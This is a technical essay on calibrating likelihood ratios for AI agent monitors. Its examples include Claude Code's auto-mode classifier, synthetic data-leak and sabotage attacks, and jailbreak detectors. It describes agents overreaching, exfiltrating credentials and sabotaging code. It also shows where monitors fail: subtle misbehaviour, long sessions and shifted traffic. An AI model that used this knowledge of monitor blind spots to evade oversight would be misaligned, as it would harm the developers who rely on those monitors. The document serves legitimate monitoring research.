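The choice of base rate changes the answer far more than the sampling error does. The base rate must also cover the same kind of tool call as the 10,000 negatives. Claude Code approves file reads and edits inside the project without consulting the classifier, and Anthropic doesn't say whether the 10,000 include such calls. If they do, the false positive rate among calls that reach the classifier is higher than 0.4%, and the likelihood ratio of a flag on those calls is lower.

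The published rates for the two stages of the pipeline allow a finer division. Stage one blocks 8.5% of benign calls and misses 6.6% of misbehaviour, which leaves three possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Share of misbehaviour | Share of benign calls | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage one allows | 6.6% | 91.5% | 0.07 |
| Stage one flags, stage two allows | 10.4% | 8.1% | 1.3 |
| Both stages flag | 83% | 0.4% | 207 |

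The ratio of 0.17 for allowed actions combines the first two rows. An action that stage two clears is still about as suspicious as before the classifier ran, and about 18 times as suspicious as one that stage one lets through. The middle ratio depends on only about five positives, so its interval runs from roughly 0.6 to 2.9. Even so, a developer sampling allowed actions for review would do well to start with those that stage two cleared.

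These intervals don't account for errors in the labels or in the choice of examples. Anthropic counted all the real traffic as benign. If one call in 1,000 was misbehaviour, about eight of the 40 flags counted as false were correct, and the ratio is nearer 260. The choice of positives may make the ratio look too high, because they came from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, and misbehaviour that nobody noticed may be harder for a classifier to detect. Anthropic also tuned stage one on the same 52 actions, which tends to make its miss rate look better than it would on new ones. Since 6.6% of 52 isn't a whole number of misses, the published rates may be averages over repeated runs, in which case the counts of 9 and 40 are only approximate.

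### The density-chasm problem

A blocked action in auto mode has one ratio, which depends on two proportions. Training a classifier to give every transcript its own ratio adds a difficulty that gets worse as the classes become easier to separate.

When two distributions barely overlap, a classifier can label almost every example correctly and reach nearly the lowest possible log loss while still estimating the ratio poorly. *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann, 2020) calls this the density-chasm problem. The paper measures the gap between the distributions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average over positives of the natural logarithm of the true ratio, in nats. In its experiments, estimates usually became severely inaccurate above about 20 nats, where a typical positive has a ratio of e²⁰, or about 500 million.

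Their simplest example has two normal distributions centred on zero, with standard deviations of 1 and one millionth. The classifier has a single parameter and the correct form, and a grid search finds the minimum of the loss, so any large error must come from the sample. With 10,000 samples from each distribution, the estimate was still far from the truth. Only about one draw in 1.25 million from the broad distribution lands within a millionth of zero, so 10,000 draws almost certainly include none where the ratio is large. The divergence in this example is only about 13 nats, so the estimate can be badly wrong even when the divergence is under 20.

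More data helps slowly because examples from the broad distribution become about 2.7 times rarer with each extra nat of log ratio. Consistent with this, Rhodes and colleagues found that the error fell linearly as the sample grew exponentially.

Their remedy is to build a chain of intermediate datasets between the two classes. If p₀ is the distribution of positives, p_m that of negatives, and p₁, p₂ and so on lie between them, then

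p₀ / p_m = (p₀ / p₁) × (p₁ / p₂) × … × (p_{m−1} / p_m).

Rhodes and colleagues make the intermediate examples by pairing positives with negatives at random, then either averaging the two with gradually changing weights or replacing one part at a time. They train a classifier on each pair of neighbouring datasets. These tasks are hard enough that a poor ratio estimate noticeably increases the loss, and multiplying the ratios gives the original ratio. On the simple example, this telescoping method did better with 100 samples than a single classifier did with 100,000. On 320-dimensional normal data, it accurately estimated divergences of up to 80 nats.

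Srivastava, Han and colleagues, including Rhodes and Gutmann, later found a flaw in this approach (*Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy*, 2023). Each classifier in the chain learns from two neighbouring datasets but must then give a ratio for examples from the original classes, which may look like neither. In their test with two narrow, well-separated normal distributions and three intermediate ones, all four classifiers were accurate on their own training distributions but inaccurate on the original classes, and their product was wrong too. Rhodes and colleagues had noticed the mismatch earlier but hadn't found it a problem in their experiments.

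Srivastava and colleagues instead train one classifier to distinguish positives, negatives and one or more auxiliary datasets that overlap both classes. In the example with two narrow distributions, the auxiliary data come from a single broad distribution that covers the gap. The log ratio is h_M(x) − h_B(x), where h_M(x) and h_B(x) are the classifier's outputs for the two original classes, before conversion to probabilities and adjusted for class sizes. Because the classifier trains on all the datasets together, it is never applied to a region where it had no training data.

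These methods are more relevant to a developer who takes ratios directly from a probe on thousands of activations than to one who calibrates a single score. Calibrating a single score rarely runs into a density chasm. The model with two normal distributions has a divergence of only 4.5 nats, and the class averages would have to be more than six standard deviations apart for it to reach 20. The methods make better use of the existing examples but don't add any, so if an unusual kind of benign work is absent from the negatives, mixing those examples won't reveal how the monitor scores it. The 100-sample result also relied on Rhodes and colleagues giving each classifier the correct form and the true value of its constant term, which nobody knows for agent transcripts.

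### Shrinking and bounding the ratio

When there are too few data to support a large ratio, a developer can report a smaller one, most simply the end of the interval nearest 1. In Morrison and Poh's example, an expert whose interval runs from 100 to 10,000 would report "at least 100". For auto mode, this method gives a ratio of 148 for a blocked action and 0.31 for an allowed one.

Forensic scientists disagree about whether such an interval makes sense. Frequentists think the ratio needs a margin of error because it estimates an unknown true value, while subjectivist Bayesians treat it as the expert's own belief, which already includes every source of uncertainty. Morrison (2017), in *What should a forensic practitioner's likelihood ratio be?*, observes that the two sides end up doing much the same thing. A Bayesian who starts from uninformative priors gets flatter distributions when data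 are few, and so a ratio closer to 1. Morrison proposes that both sides use methods that shrink the ratio towards 1, and choose among those methods by testing their performance.

Regularised logistic calibration shrinks the ratio towards 1 by flattening the fitted line. For each calibration score, Morrison and Poh add two invented examples with that score, one labelled positive and one labelled negative. All the invented examples together have the same total weight as five real ones. On their own, they would give every score a ratio of 1, so they pull the line's slope towards zero. Their influence decreases as real data accumulate.

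Morrison and Poh compared this with other methods on a disputed phone recording that came from one of two sisters. They had five known recordings of each sister. The ratios here say how much more probable a recording is if the elder sister is speaking:

| Method | Highest ratio for a known recording of the elder sister | Ratio for the disputed recording |
|---|---|---|
| Normal densities, shared spread | 3 × 10⁴⁰ | 6 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
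| Bayesian, uninformative priors | 4,876 | 1 / 2,439 |
| Regularised logistic calibration | 9.6 | 1 / 4.6 |
| Empirical bounds on the first method | 5 | 1 / 5 |

All four methods favour the younger sister for the disputed recording, but ten recordings are too few to justify odds of a billion billion to one. The last two methods give ratios close to the sample size.

Shrinkage reduces accuracy when the data support the larger ratios. Regularisation raised Cllr from 0.169 to 0.181 and from 0.104 to 0.115 on two sets of face-comparison scores, and from 0.021 to 0.104 on glass fragments. Morrison and Poh still prefer regularised logistic calibration, because it preserves the order of the scores and doesn't assume normal distributions. They concede that the weight of five examples is arbitrary and probably too heavy, and advise fixing the weight before looking at the data.

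Empirical lower and upper bounds leave moderate ratios alone and cut off the extremes. *Forensic Activity Classification Using Digital Traces from iPhones* applies them after logistic calibration, and the Netherlands Forensic Institute's *lir.algorithms.bayeserror module* provides software to compute them. The idea builds on the earlier comparison with never flagging anything. At prior odds of 1 to θ, where the threshold for flagging is a ratio of θ, the error rate divided by π is the miss rate plus θ times the false positive rate, and never flagging costs 1. The method adds one invented misleading case to each class and finds the largest θ for which

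(m + 1) / (N_M + 1) + θ × (f + 1) / (N_B + 1) < 1.

Here m is the number of positives with ratios of θ or less, and f is the number of negatives with ratios above θ. The result is the upper bound, and any larger ratio is reduced to it. This bound corresponds to the rarest misbehaviour for which the monitor would still be better than having no monitor if the developer had been slightly unlucky with the sample.

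For auto mode, m is 9 and f is 40, so the condition is

10 / 53 + θ × 41 / 10,001 < 1,

which holds for θ up to about 198. The bound therefore lowers the flag's ratio only from 207 to 198. The equivalent calculation for allowed actions raises their ratio from 0.17 to 0.19. Both changes are small because one extra case matters little beside 40 false flags or 9 misses.

The empirical bound is less conservative when there are no false flags. It is about 29,400 when none of 37,500 benign cases are flagged and 40 of 50 positives are caught. The rule of three supports only 10,000 from the same benign data, so the empirical bound is unsuitable for a developer who wants 95% confidence in a minimum ratio.

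For a monitor with continuous scores, the bound grows more slowly than the number of benign examples. In the model with two normal distributions, 10,000 benign examples and plentiful positives give an upper bound of about 1,200 if each range of scores contains its expected number of cases. A million benign examples raise it to about 20,000. With only 10,000, the bound would reduce the ratio for a score of 4 from its correct value of 1,800 to 1,200.

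For the deepfake detector, the bounds reduced the largest ratio from about ten billion to 98. About 36% of the images had ratios outside the bounds, so the method discarded many distinctions among the stronger cases. Guo and colleagues computed the bounds on the same images they used to fit the densities. Cllr was 0.036 on those images but 0.29 on separate test images, so scores from new images might well have given tighter bounds.

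Shrinkage suits a courtroom, where the main fear is overstating the evidence. An AI developer may worry at least as much about missing sabotage. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, an upper bound of 1,200 on the likelihood ratio keeps the probability of misbehaviour at or below 11%, however extreme the score. This limit fairly reflects what the data can prove, but it doesn't mean the action is probably harmless. A developer deciding whether to look at an action should also see the unshrunk estimate and both ends of its interval.

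### Fitting the tail of benign scores

Extreme-value theory offers a way to go beyond the largest scores in the sample with weaker assumptions than a normal curve. The developer picks a high threshold u and looks only at the benign scores above it. For a wide range of distributions, the amounts by which scores exceed u approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution when u is high enough. If k of n benign scores exceed u, the estimated false positive rate at a higher score s is

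P(S > s | B) ≈ (k / n) × (1 + ξ(s − u) / σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. A positive ξ means a heavy tail, zero means an exponential one, and a negative ξ means that scores stop at a finite maximum. The advantage is that the bulk of the scores can't distort the fit, as it can in logistic calibration.

The shape is hard to estimate, though. Take 10,000 benign scores from the standard normal distribution and fit the top 100, which lie above 2.33. The standard error of ξ is then about 0.1. The next table uses the fits to estimate how often benign actions score above 4.57, where 5.8% of misbehaviour lies. It keeps the average excess over the threshold at its true value, 0.34, and varies only ξ:

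| Shape ξ | Benign actions above 4.57 | Ratio of a flag at 4.57 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 in 25,000 | 1,400 |
| 0 | 1 in 75,000 | 4,400 |
| −0.1 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 58,000 |
| −0.2 | none | infinite |
| True distribution | 1 in 410,000 | 24,000 |

Moving one standard error either side of zero changes the ratio from 4,400 to 1,400 or 58,000. At −0.2, the fitted tail ends at 4.36, so any higher score would count as proof of misbehaviour. The fit also doesn't cover the distribution of misbehaviour scores, which the developer must estimate separately.

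The method also assumes that the benign actions beyond the sample are more extreme versions of those in it. Suppose one benign action in 50,000 is an authorised security drill that always scores 5. A sample of 10,000 has an 82% chance of containing no drills, so the fitted tail would usually not account for them. But the drills would reduce the true ratio of a flag at 4.57 from 24,000 to about 2,600. Monitors that give ratings from 1 to 10 pose another problem, because their scores pile up at the maximum and leave no tail to fit.

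More benign traffic can settle much of this. Without the drills, a million benign actions would contain about two scores above 4.57, whereas the fit with ξ = 0.1 predicts 40 and the exponential fit predicts 13. With the drills, they would contain about 22, and a developer could read those transcripts to see what they have in common.

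## Where the examples of misbehaviour come from

Collecting more benign traffic improves only the estimate of the ratio's denominator. Estimating the numerator, P(x | M), requires examples that match the misbehaviour that will occur in deployment, and no simulator produces those. Developers instead use incidents that somebody noticed, or examples that people and models wrote for the purpose, and the estimate depends on which source they use.

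### Misbehaviour as a composite hypothesis

Statisticians call a hypothesis simple if it specifies one probability distribution and composite if it allows several. Misbehaviour is composite. Leaking an access token and planting a subtle bug leave different transcripts and get different scores, so each kind of misbehaviour, M_k, has its own ratio:

r_k(x) = P(x | M_k) / P(x | B).

Suppose monitor scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 0 for benign behaviour, 3 for blatant misbehaviour and 1 for subtle misbehaviour. A score of 4 has a likelihood ratio of 1,808 for blatant misbehaviour and 33 for subtle misbehaviour. A score of 1 has ratios of 0.22 and 1.65 respectively, so it is evidence against blatant misbehaviour and weak evidence for subtle misbehaviour.

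One response is to average. If a share w_k of all misbehaviour is of kind k, then

r(x) = Σ w_k r_k(x).

If each kind of misbehaviour is equally common, the likelihood ratio at a score of 4 is 921. If 90% of misbehaviour is subtle, it is 211. A likelihood ratio for "misbehaviour" therefore depends on the relative base rates of the different kinds, though not on how common misbehaviour is overall.

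Another response is to take the largest r_k for each action. An average can't exceed its largest term, so no mixture of the listed kinds has a higher ratio. This makes the maximum useful for clearing actions. For example, the maximum is 0.61 at a score of 0, so that score lowers the odds of misbehaviour for any mixture of those kinds. But the maximum isn't a calibrated ratio. It averages 1.68 over benign conduct in this example, where a calibrated ratio would average 1.

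The most cautious response is to choose, before seeing any action, the kind or mixture of misbehaviour that is hardest to tell from benign conduct. Statisticians call this the least favourable distribution, and here it is subtle misbehaviour. If the developer flags scores above 3.09, which 0.1% of benign actions exceed, the monitor catches 46% of blatant misbehaviour but only 1.8% of subtle misbehaviour. The developer can then guarantee that the monitor catches at least 1.8% of either kind and that a flag has a likelihood ratio of at least 18.

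| Response | Ratio at a score of 4 | Ratio at a score of 1 | Claim it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, equal shares | 921 | 0.94 | How probable misbehaviour is, if the shares and the base rate are right |
| Maximum | 1,808 | 1.65 | No mixture of the listed kinds makes misbehaviour more probable than this |
| Least favourable | 33 | 1.65 | The monitor catches at least a stated share of every listed kind |

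At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a score of 4 means the probability of misbehaviour is 8.4% if blatant and subtle misbehaviour are equally common, 15% if all of it is blatant, and 0.3% if all of it is subtle. If a developer reports the likelihood ratio for each kind, other people can apply their own estimates of how common each kind is.

None of the three responses covers kinds of misbehaviour that the developer didn't list. Listing every conceivable kind doesn't help, because some harmful actions look exactly like ordinary work. Their likelihood ratio is 1 at every score, so a guarantee that includes them is worthless.

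### Auto mode tested on different positives

In the published figures for Claude Code's auto mode, the classifier's miss rate varies with the source of the positives. The classifier missed 17% of 52 real overreaching actions in March 2026, but only 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data outside the company, even though many of the synthetic attempts were disguised. Anthropic generated these attempts, which included uploading sensitive data, pushing code to untrusted repositories and hiding credentials in web addresses.

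Anthropic's review of the misses on real actions suggests why. In most of the cases reviewed, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a pull request hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the branch's history. That mistake is probably less likely when an agent sends credentials to an outside server.

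Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) adds two more sets of examples. For the first, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment, and in each session the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands and the classifier blocked 937. For the second, the AI safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier after seeing some of the attacks, and Apollo then tested it again.

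| Positives | Classifier | Missed | Ratio of an allowed action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 real overreaching actions | March | 17% | 0.17 |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | March | 5.7% | 0.06 |
| 1,053 substituted commands | Later version | 11% | 0.11 |
| Apollo's synthetic attacks | Later version, before strengthening | 12% | 0.12 |
| Apollo's synthetic attacks | After strengthening | 7% | 0.07 |

The last column assumes that the false positive rate stayed low, which makes the likelihood ratio for an allowed action almost equal to the miss rate. This ratio differs threefold between the two March sets. The ratio for a flagged action hardly changes, from 207 on the real actions to 236 on the synthetic leaks. The choice of positive examples therefore matters most to someone who wants to treat an unflagged action as safe.

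The classifier changed between March and August, so the table isn't a controlled comparison. Only the two March rows show the effect of different positives on one classifier, and only the two Apollo rows show the effect of a different classifier on the same positives.

The 7% miss rate partly reflects attacks that Anthropic had used to strengthen the classifier. On attacks that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. If the old version missed 12% of these attacks too, the new one would miss about 8%. Anthropic warns against reading 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, because the attacks are more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. It doesn't report a false positive rate for the new version. If that rate had risen from 0.4% to 0.6%, the likelihood ratio of a flag would have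 fallen from 220 to 155, even though the new version misses fewer attacks.

In the UK AI Security Institute's study *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), one monitor's miss rate ranged from 0.2% to 23% across sets of synthetic examples.

Real positives are also a biased sample, because they include only the cases that a person or a system noticed. For another comparison in August, Anthropic had a model grade production sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged. The model graded each session for severity and for how explicitly the user had requested the action, to separate harm that the agent caused on its own initiative from harm that the user ordered. Sessions that the pipeline missed were not graded. AISI had a similar problem with a monitor for cheating in its capability tests. It estimated the miss rate from cases that people had found by hand,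 and it treats the monitor's counts of cheating as lower bounds.

### Learning from an imperfect simulator

Scientists who train classifiers on simulated data have studied both errors in the simulator and errors that the learned likelihood ratio can have even when the simulator is accurate.

Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021), in *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, studied the first problem by assuming that the simulator was perfect. They trained each method on seven test problems, including epidemics, queues and colliding black holes, using between about 1,000 and 131,000 simulations. Each method returned a region that should contain the true parameter with a stated probability, such as 95%. They then counted how often the region did contain it on new simulations.

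Every method, including classifiers that estimate likelihood ratios, gave regions that were too small on at least one problem. The overconfidence tended to be worse with few simulations, but many simulations didn't always prevent it. Averaging five networks trained separately on the same data consistently made the regions more reliable, though some were still too small. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (Delaunoy, 2024) describes two later remedies. One, called balancing, adds a constraint to training that favours underconfident answers. The other uses Bayesian neural networks, which represent uncertainty about their weights and can work with few simulations.

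These remedies don't help if the simulator is wrong, a problem statisticians call misspecification. *Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification* (2025) gives a simple example of a simulator that adds a fixed offset λ to every measurement. Some parameter value still reproduces the real data perfectly, but that value is wrong by λ, and collecting more data doesn't correct it. *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2025) explains that, in general, inference settles on a "pseudo-true" parameter.

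A monitor calibrated on synthetic misbehaviour can have the same fault. Suppose synthetic examples score around 3 but real misbehaviour scores around 2, because real agents are less obvious. The developer would assign a ratio of 1,808 to a score of 4, when the correct ratio is 403. A score of 1 would get a ratio of 0.22, which is evidence against misbehaviour, when the correct ratio is 1. Testing on more synthetic examples wouldn't reveal either error, because those would also score around 3.

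The obvious check is to compare simulated and real data directly, which *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025), a practical guide, recommends doing before any inference. In its example, ball throws are simulated with a weak tailwind, and a real throw in a strong gust lands beyond every simulated one. *Robust Simulation Based Inference* (Tomaselli, Ventura and Wasserman, 2025) offers a formal test of fit. It also develops methods that remain valid when the model is wrong, by estimating the parameter that brings the model closest to the real distribution.

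Anthropic's March figures allow a rough check of this kind. If the real overreaching actions were as easy to detect as the synthetic leaks, the classifier would have missed about three of the 52. It missed about nine, and under that assumption the chance of missing that many is about 1 in 400. The synthetic leaks, which Anthropic built to test something else, therefore can't stand in for overreaching actions.

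When real cases are few, passing such a check means less than failing it. A monitor that catches 94% of synthetic examples but only 80% of real ones would still have about an 11% chance of catching all ten cases in a sample of ten real ones. *A Review of Diffusion-based Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) concludes that no method fully corrects for a simulator with the wrong structure, so checks remain essential.

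### Control data in particle physics

Particle physicists use real collisions to correct what their classifiers learned from simulation. *Classification without labels* (Metodiev, Nachman and Thaler, 2017) notes that simulation errors affect all existing classifiers of this type at the Large Hadron Collider, and that physicists correct for them afterwards. The correction can be a scale factor, which is the rate at which the classifier accepts a type of event in real control data divided by the rate in simulation.

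Control data need not have a label on every event. Metodiev and colleagues show that two real samples are enough if physicists know what fraction of each is signal. In terms of monitors, if f₁ and f₂ are the fractions of misbehaviour in two samples, then

flag rate in sample 1 = f₁ × TPR + (1 − f₁) × FPR,
flag rate in sample 2 = f₂ × TPR + (1 − f₂) × FPR,

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Suppose a monitor flags 41% of a sample that is half misbehaviour, and 9% of a sample that is one-tenth misbehaviour. Solving the equations gives a true positive rate of 81% and a false positive rate of 1%.

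For agents, the best control data may be minor misbehaviour that happens often, such as exceeding a user's instructions. If a monitor catches 95% of synthetic cases and 80% of real ones, the scale factor is 80/95, or about 0.84. Applying that factor to sabotage assumes that synthetic sabotage is as unrealistic as the synthetic minor misbehaviour. Metodiev and colleagues warn of a similar uncertainty when physicists train a classifier on one type of collision and use it on another. Anthropic wrote in March that it didn't currently see models pursuing goals of their own in practice. Without real cases of such behaviour, a developer can't check how realistic the synthetic ones are.

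### Misbehaviour among the negatives

Developers usually take their negatives from ordinary traffic, and nobody reads all of it. If a fraction ε of these "benign" examples is really misbehaviour, the estimated denominator is

(1 − ε) P(x | B) + ε P(x | M).

Dividing P(x | M) by this sum gives the ratio that the developer will estimate, written in terms of the true ratio r:

r_est = r / (1 − ε + εr).

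This is a special case of a formula that Metodiev and colleagues derive for any two mixed samples. As r grows, the estimate approaches 1/ε and never exceeds it. With one hidden case per 1,000 negatives, the limit is 1,000:

| True ratio | Estimated ratio when ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 9.9 |
| 100 | 91 |
| 1,000 | 500 |
| 10,000 | 909 |
| 100,000 | 990 |

Ratios below 100 barely change, but the large ratios that matter for rare misbehaviour become almost indistinguishable. Suppose the base rate in deployment is also 1 in 1,000. An action with a true ratio of 10,000 has a 91% probability of being misbehaviour, but the estimated ratio of 909 gives only 48%. Even if the true ratio were infinite, the estimated ratio would give a probability of about 50%.

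The estimate still rises with the true ratio, so contamination doesn't change the order in which a reviewer should read actions. Metodiev and colleagues prove that an optimal classifier for telling two mixed samples apart is also optimal for telling the pure classes apart, as long as the samples contain those classes in different proportions. A developer could therefore, in theory, train a monitor without any labels, using traffic from two agents that misbehave at different rates.

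This is impractical when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of one agent's actions and 1 in 10,000 of the other's are misbehaviour. An action with a true likelihood ratio of 100 would be only about 9% more common in the first agent's traffic, and the classifier would have to detect that difference among all the other differences between the agents. The theorem also assumes that each class has the same distribution in both samples.

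A developer who knows ε can undo the contamination:

r = (1 − ε) r_est / (1 − ε r_est).

But the correction is unstable near the limit. An estimate of 909 is corrected to about 10,000 if ε is 0.001, and to about 1,700 if ε is 0.0005. If the developer assumes 0.0012, the formula gives a negative number. Checking the highest-scoring negatives by hand is more reliable, because the hidden cases that distort large ratios are among them.

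### Positive and unlabelled data

The developer can also treat ordinary traffic as unlabelled instead of benign, and use methods that learn from confirmed positives and unlabelled examples. *Positive-Unlabeled Classification under Class Prior Shift and Asymmetric Error* (Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama, 2018) uses the ratio of positives to all traffic, P(x | M) / P(x). Multiplying this ratio by π, the base rate in the unlabelled traffic, gives the probability of misbehaviour. That probability can't exceed 1, so the ratio can't exceed 1/π, which is the same limit as before but no longer causes an error. The estimate of 909 in the earlier example was wrong as a ratio of misbehaviour to benign conduct, but as a ratio of misbehaviour to all traffic it gives the correct probability of 91% when multiplied by the base rate of 0.001.

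A classifier can also learn from such data directly. If ℓ₊ is the loss from treating an example as positive and ℓ₋ the loss from treating it as negative, the expected loss over all traffic is

π E_M[ℓ₊ − ℓ₋] + E_U[ℓ₋],

where E_M is an average over positives and E_U an average over unlabelled traffic. The last term treats all traffic as benign. The first term then removes the part of that loss due to hidden misbehaviour and adds the correct loss for it. No labelled negatives are needed, but π is.

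Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama tested their methods with 500 positives and 2,000 unlabelled examples. In one test, the task was to separate even from odd handwritten digits, with 30% positives in the unlabelled data and 50% in the test data. Their ratio method was 83.6% accurate when they gave it the correct test base rate and 78.8% when they gave it 30%. The lowest base rate in their tests was 30%, so the results are little evidence of how well the methods would work for misbehaviour with a base rate of 1 in 10,000.

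Even if π is unknown, the data put an upper limit on it. Suppose 10% of positives get a monitor's top score, and so does 0.1% of all traffic. At most 1% of the traffic can be misbehaviour, because otherwise the top score would be more common. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) shows when such data determine the clean distributions. Its method attributes as much of the mixture to contamination as the data allow, which is correct only if neither true class distribution is itself a mixture containing the other. *Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing Under Contaminated Likelihoods* (2014) drops that condition and derives decision rules that are robust to uncertainty about the contamination.

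For monitors, the assumption least likely to hold is that hidden misbehaviour resembles the confirmed cases. If people notice deleted branches but never subtle bugs, all the confirmed cases are deletions and all the bugs remain in the unlabelled traffic. The method then treats the bugs as ordinary work, and nothing in the data reveals the mistake.

### Human labellers and rare events

People tend to miss rare things when searching for them, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) studied this effect in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, using a platform where users compete for prizes by labelling medical images. They asked 290 participants to identify cancerous white blood cells, which made up 20% of the unlabelled images. Participants also received feedback on their answers to other images mixed in with these.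 Cancerous cells made up 20% of the feedback images for some participants and 50% for others.

When 20% of the cells in the feedback were cancerous, individual participants missed roughly 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells and raised false alarms on 10% to 15% of the healthy ones. Balanced feedback reduced the misses and increased the false alarms, although the images to be labelled were the same.

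Adding more labellers doesn't always help, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Epping and colleagues also reanalysed a laboratory experiment in which 10% of the cells were cancerous and the average participant missed 51% of them. Groups of seven, deciding by majority vote, missed even more. If each person is more likely to be wrong than right, a majority vote is more likely to be wrong the larger the group.

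Asking for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers gave the best results under unbalanced feedback. Epping and colleagues fitted a straight line to the log odds, as in logistic calibration, first for each participant and then for the average of nine participants. The resulting combined labels missed about 9% of cancerous cells with about 3% false alarms, while combined yes-or-no labels missed 28%. Image classifiers trained on those yes-or-no labels missed 24%, so most of the labellers' bias passed to the models.

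Reviewers of agent transcripts face much rarer events, and their false alarms may do more damage than their misses. The hypothetical monitor from the first section raises 10,089 flags per million actions, of which 90 are real. If reviewers miss 40% of the real cases and wrongly confirm 1% of the others, they confirm 54 real cases and 100 false ones, so about 65% of the "confirmed misbehaviour" is benign. Suppose a developer uses these cases to calibrate a second monitor, which gives the benign ones the same kind of scores as ordinary work. Every large likelihood ratio will then be estimated at about a third of its true value.

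Balanced feedback could lower the share of confirmed cases that are real. If it halved the miss rate to 20% but doubled the rate of wrong confirmations to 2%, that share would fall from 35% to 26%. A second, careful review of the 154 confirmed cases would help more, and would take little work compared with reading 10,089 flags.

### Labels that measure something else

Automatic labels can contain errors that even careful reading would not prevent. Guo, Deng and colleagues (*Just Ask Jev*, 2026) combined 44 existing benchmarks into RLCDAlignBench, which covers ten kinds of failure, including deception, prompt injection and reward hacking. They used it to test Jev, a commercial model that answers questions with probabilities, and then examined cases where Jev confidently disagreed with the benchmark's label.

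Guo and colleagues' audit found problems with the labels of eight benchmarks. In four of them, the problem came from the rule or language model that assigned the labels. One benchmark was meant to test whether a model gives in to a user's mistaken belief, but its label recorded only whether the answer was correct. When they gave Jev the true answer, its area under the ROC curve (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) rose from 0.54 to 0.94 on the official label. On a label that recorded whether the answer had moved towards the user's suggestion, the same change lowered it from 0.71 to 0.29. Calibrating a monitor on the official label would therefore give likelihood ratios for wrong answers rather than for giving in to the user.

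The other four benchmarks came from MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text-based games. Their labels depend on the consequences that annotators recorded for each choice, but the monitor's input doesn't include those consequences. Even when a label is right, a low ratio may therefore reflect missing information in the input.

Only 11 of the 44 benchmarks had labels from a fixed rule and a known answer, or from a scorer that had been checked against human judgements. Twenty-five had no such validation. In a benchmark that tests whether models decline unanswerable questions, two language models assigned labels using the same official instructions but agreed barely more often than chance (a kappa of 0.05, where 1 is perfect agreement). With labels like these, replacing the model that assigns them could change the likelihood ratio more than replacing the monitor.

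## When the ratio changes between settings

A likelihood ratio measured in one setting is correct in another if P(x | M) and P(x | B) stay the same and only the base rate changes. Statisticians call this label shift. *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, a 2026 theory paper, attributes the popularity of this assumption to its intuitive appeal and ease of computation. Those advantages give no reason to expect the assumption to hold for AI agents, whose work varies from one deployment to the next.

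### A change in the mix of tasks

Suppose a monitor catches 80% of misbehaviour whatever the agent is working on. It flags 0.2% of benign text editing and 4% of benign administrative work, because changing permissions and restarting servers look like things a harmful agent would do. The developer calibrates it on traffic that is 90% editing, then deploys it where half the work is administrative.

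| Benign work | False positive rate | Ratio of a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Editing only | 0.2% | 400 |
| Administration only | 4% | 20 |
| 90% editing, 10% administration | 0.58% | 138 |
| Half of each | 2.1% | 38 |

The monitor behaves as before on each kind of work, but the likelihood ratio of a flag falls from 138 to 38. Suppose also that 1 in 10,000 editing actions and 1 in 1,000 administrative actions are misbehaviour. The new mix then raises the base rate from 0.019% to 0.055%. A developer who updates the base rate but keeps the old ratio would estimate a 7% probability that a flagged action is misbehaviour, when the correct figure is 2%.

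The solution is to condition on the kind of task, z:

P(M | x, z) / P(B | x, z) = P(M | z) / P(B | z) × P(x | M, z) / P(x | B, z).

The separate ratios, 400 for edits and 20 for administrative actions, are correct in both deployments. With the base rate for each task, they give a probability of misbehaviour of 3.8% for a flagged edit and 2.0% for a flagged administrative action. Finer categories each contain fewer positives, so a developer may have to estimate the false positive rate separately for each task and use one true positive rate for all of them.

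Session length may need the same treatment. In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues tested monitors on artificially lengthened records of agents making bank transfers. Beyond 30,000 tokens, standard monitors on average gave benign records higher suspicion scores than malicious ones. A score that suggests misbehaviour in a short session could therefore be evidence against it in a long one.

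### False alarms on real traffic

In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) measured how a change of benign data affects detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model produce content it would normally refuse. They set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of a curated set of benign instructions, then applied it to prompts from real users. One detector, MTK, flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of the benign prompts in one real-user collection, depending on which of four language models it monitored. On Llama-2 it caught 96.5% of attacks on average, so a flag had a likelihood ratio of about 19 on the curated prompts but only about 4 on the real ones.

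Resetting the threshold on real prompts brought MTK's false positive rate on Llama-2 back to 5.4%, but average detection fell to 57%. MTK detected 94% of one family of attacks but only 11% of another, SAA. On Llama-3 it detected 0.2% of SAA attacks while flagging 3.2% of benign prompts, so a flag was evidence that a prompt was not an SAA attack, with a likelihood ratio of about 0.06. Yet the area under the ROC curve for those attacks was 0.918, which would usually count as good ranking.

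The SAA scores on Llama-2 were clustered just below the threshold. Lowering the threshold until 7.6% of benign prompts were flagged raised detection from 11% to 100%. Scores in that band had a likelihood ratio of about 40, while scores above it had a ratio of about 2. The estimate of 40 is imprecise because the band contained only about 11 benign prompts. Still, a calibration method that assumes higher scores always mean higher ratios would miss this pattern.

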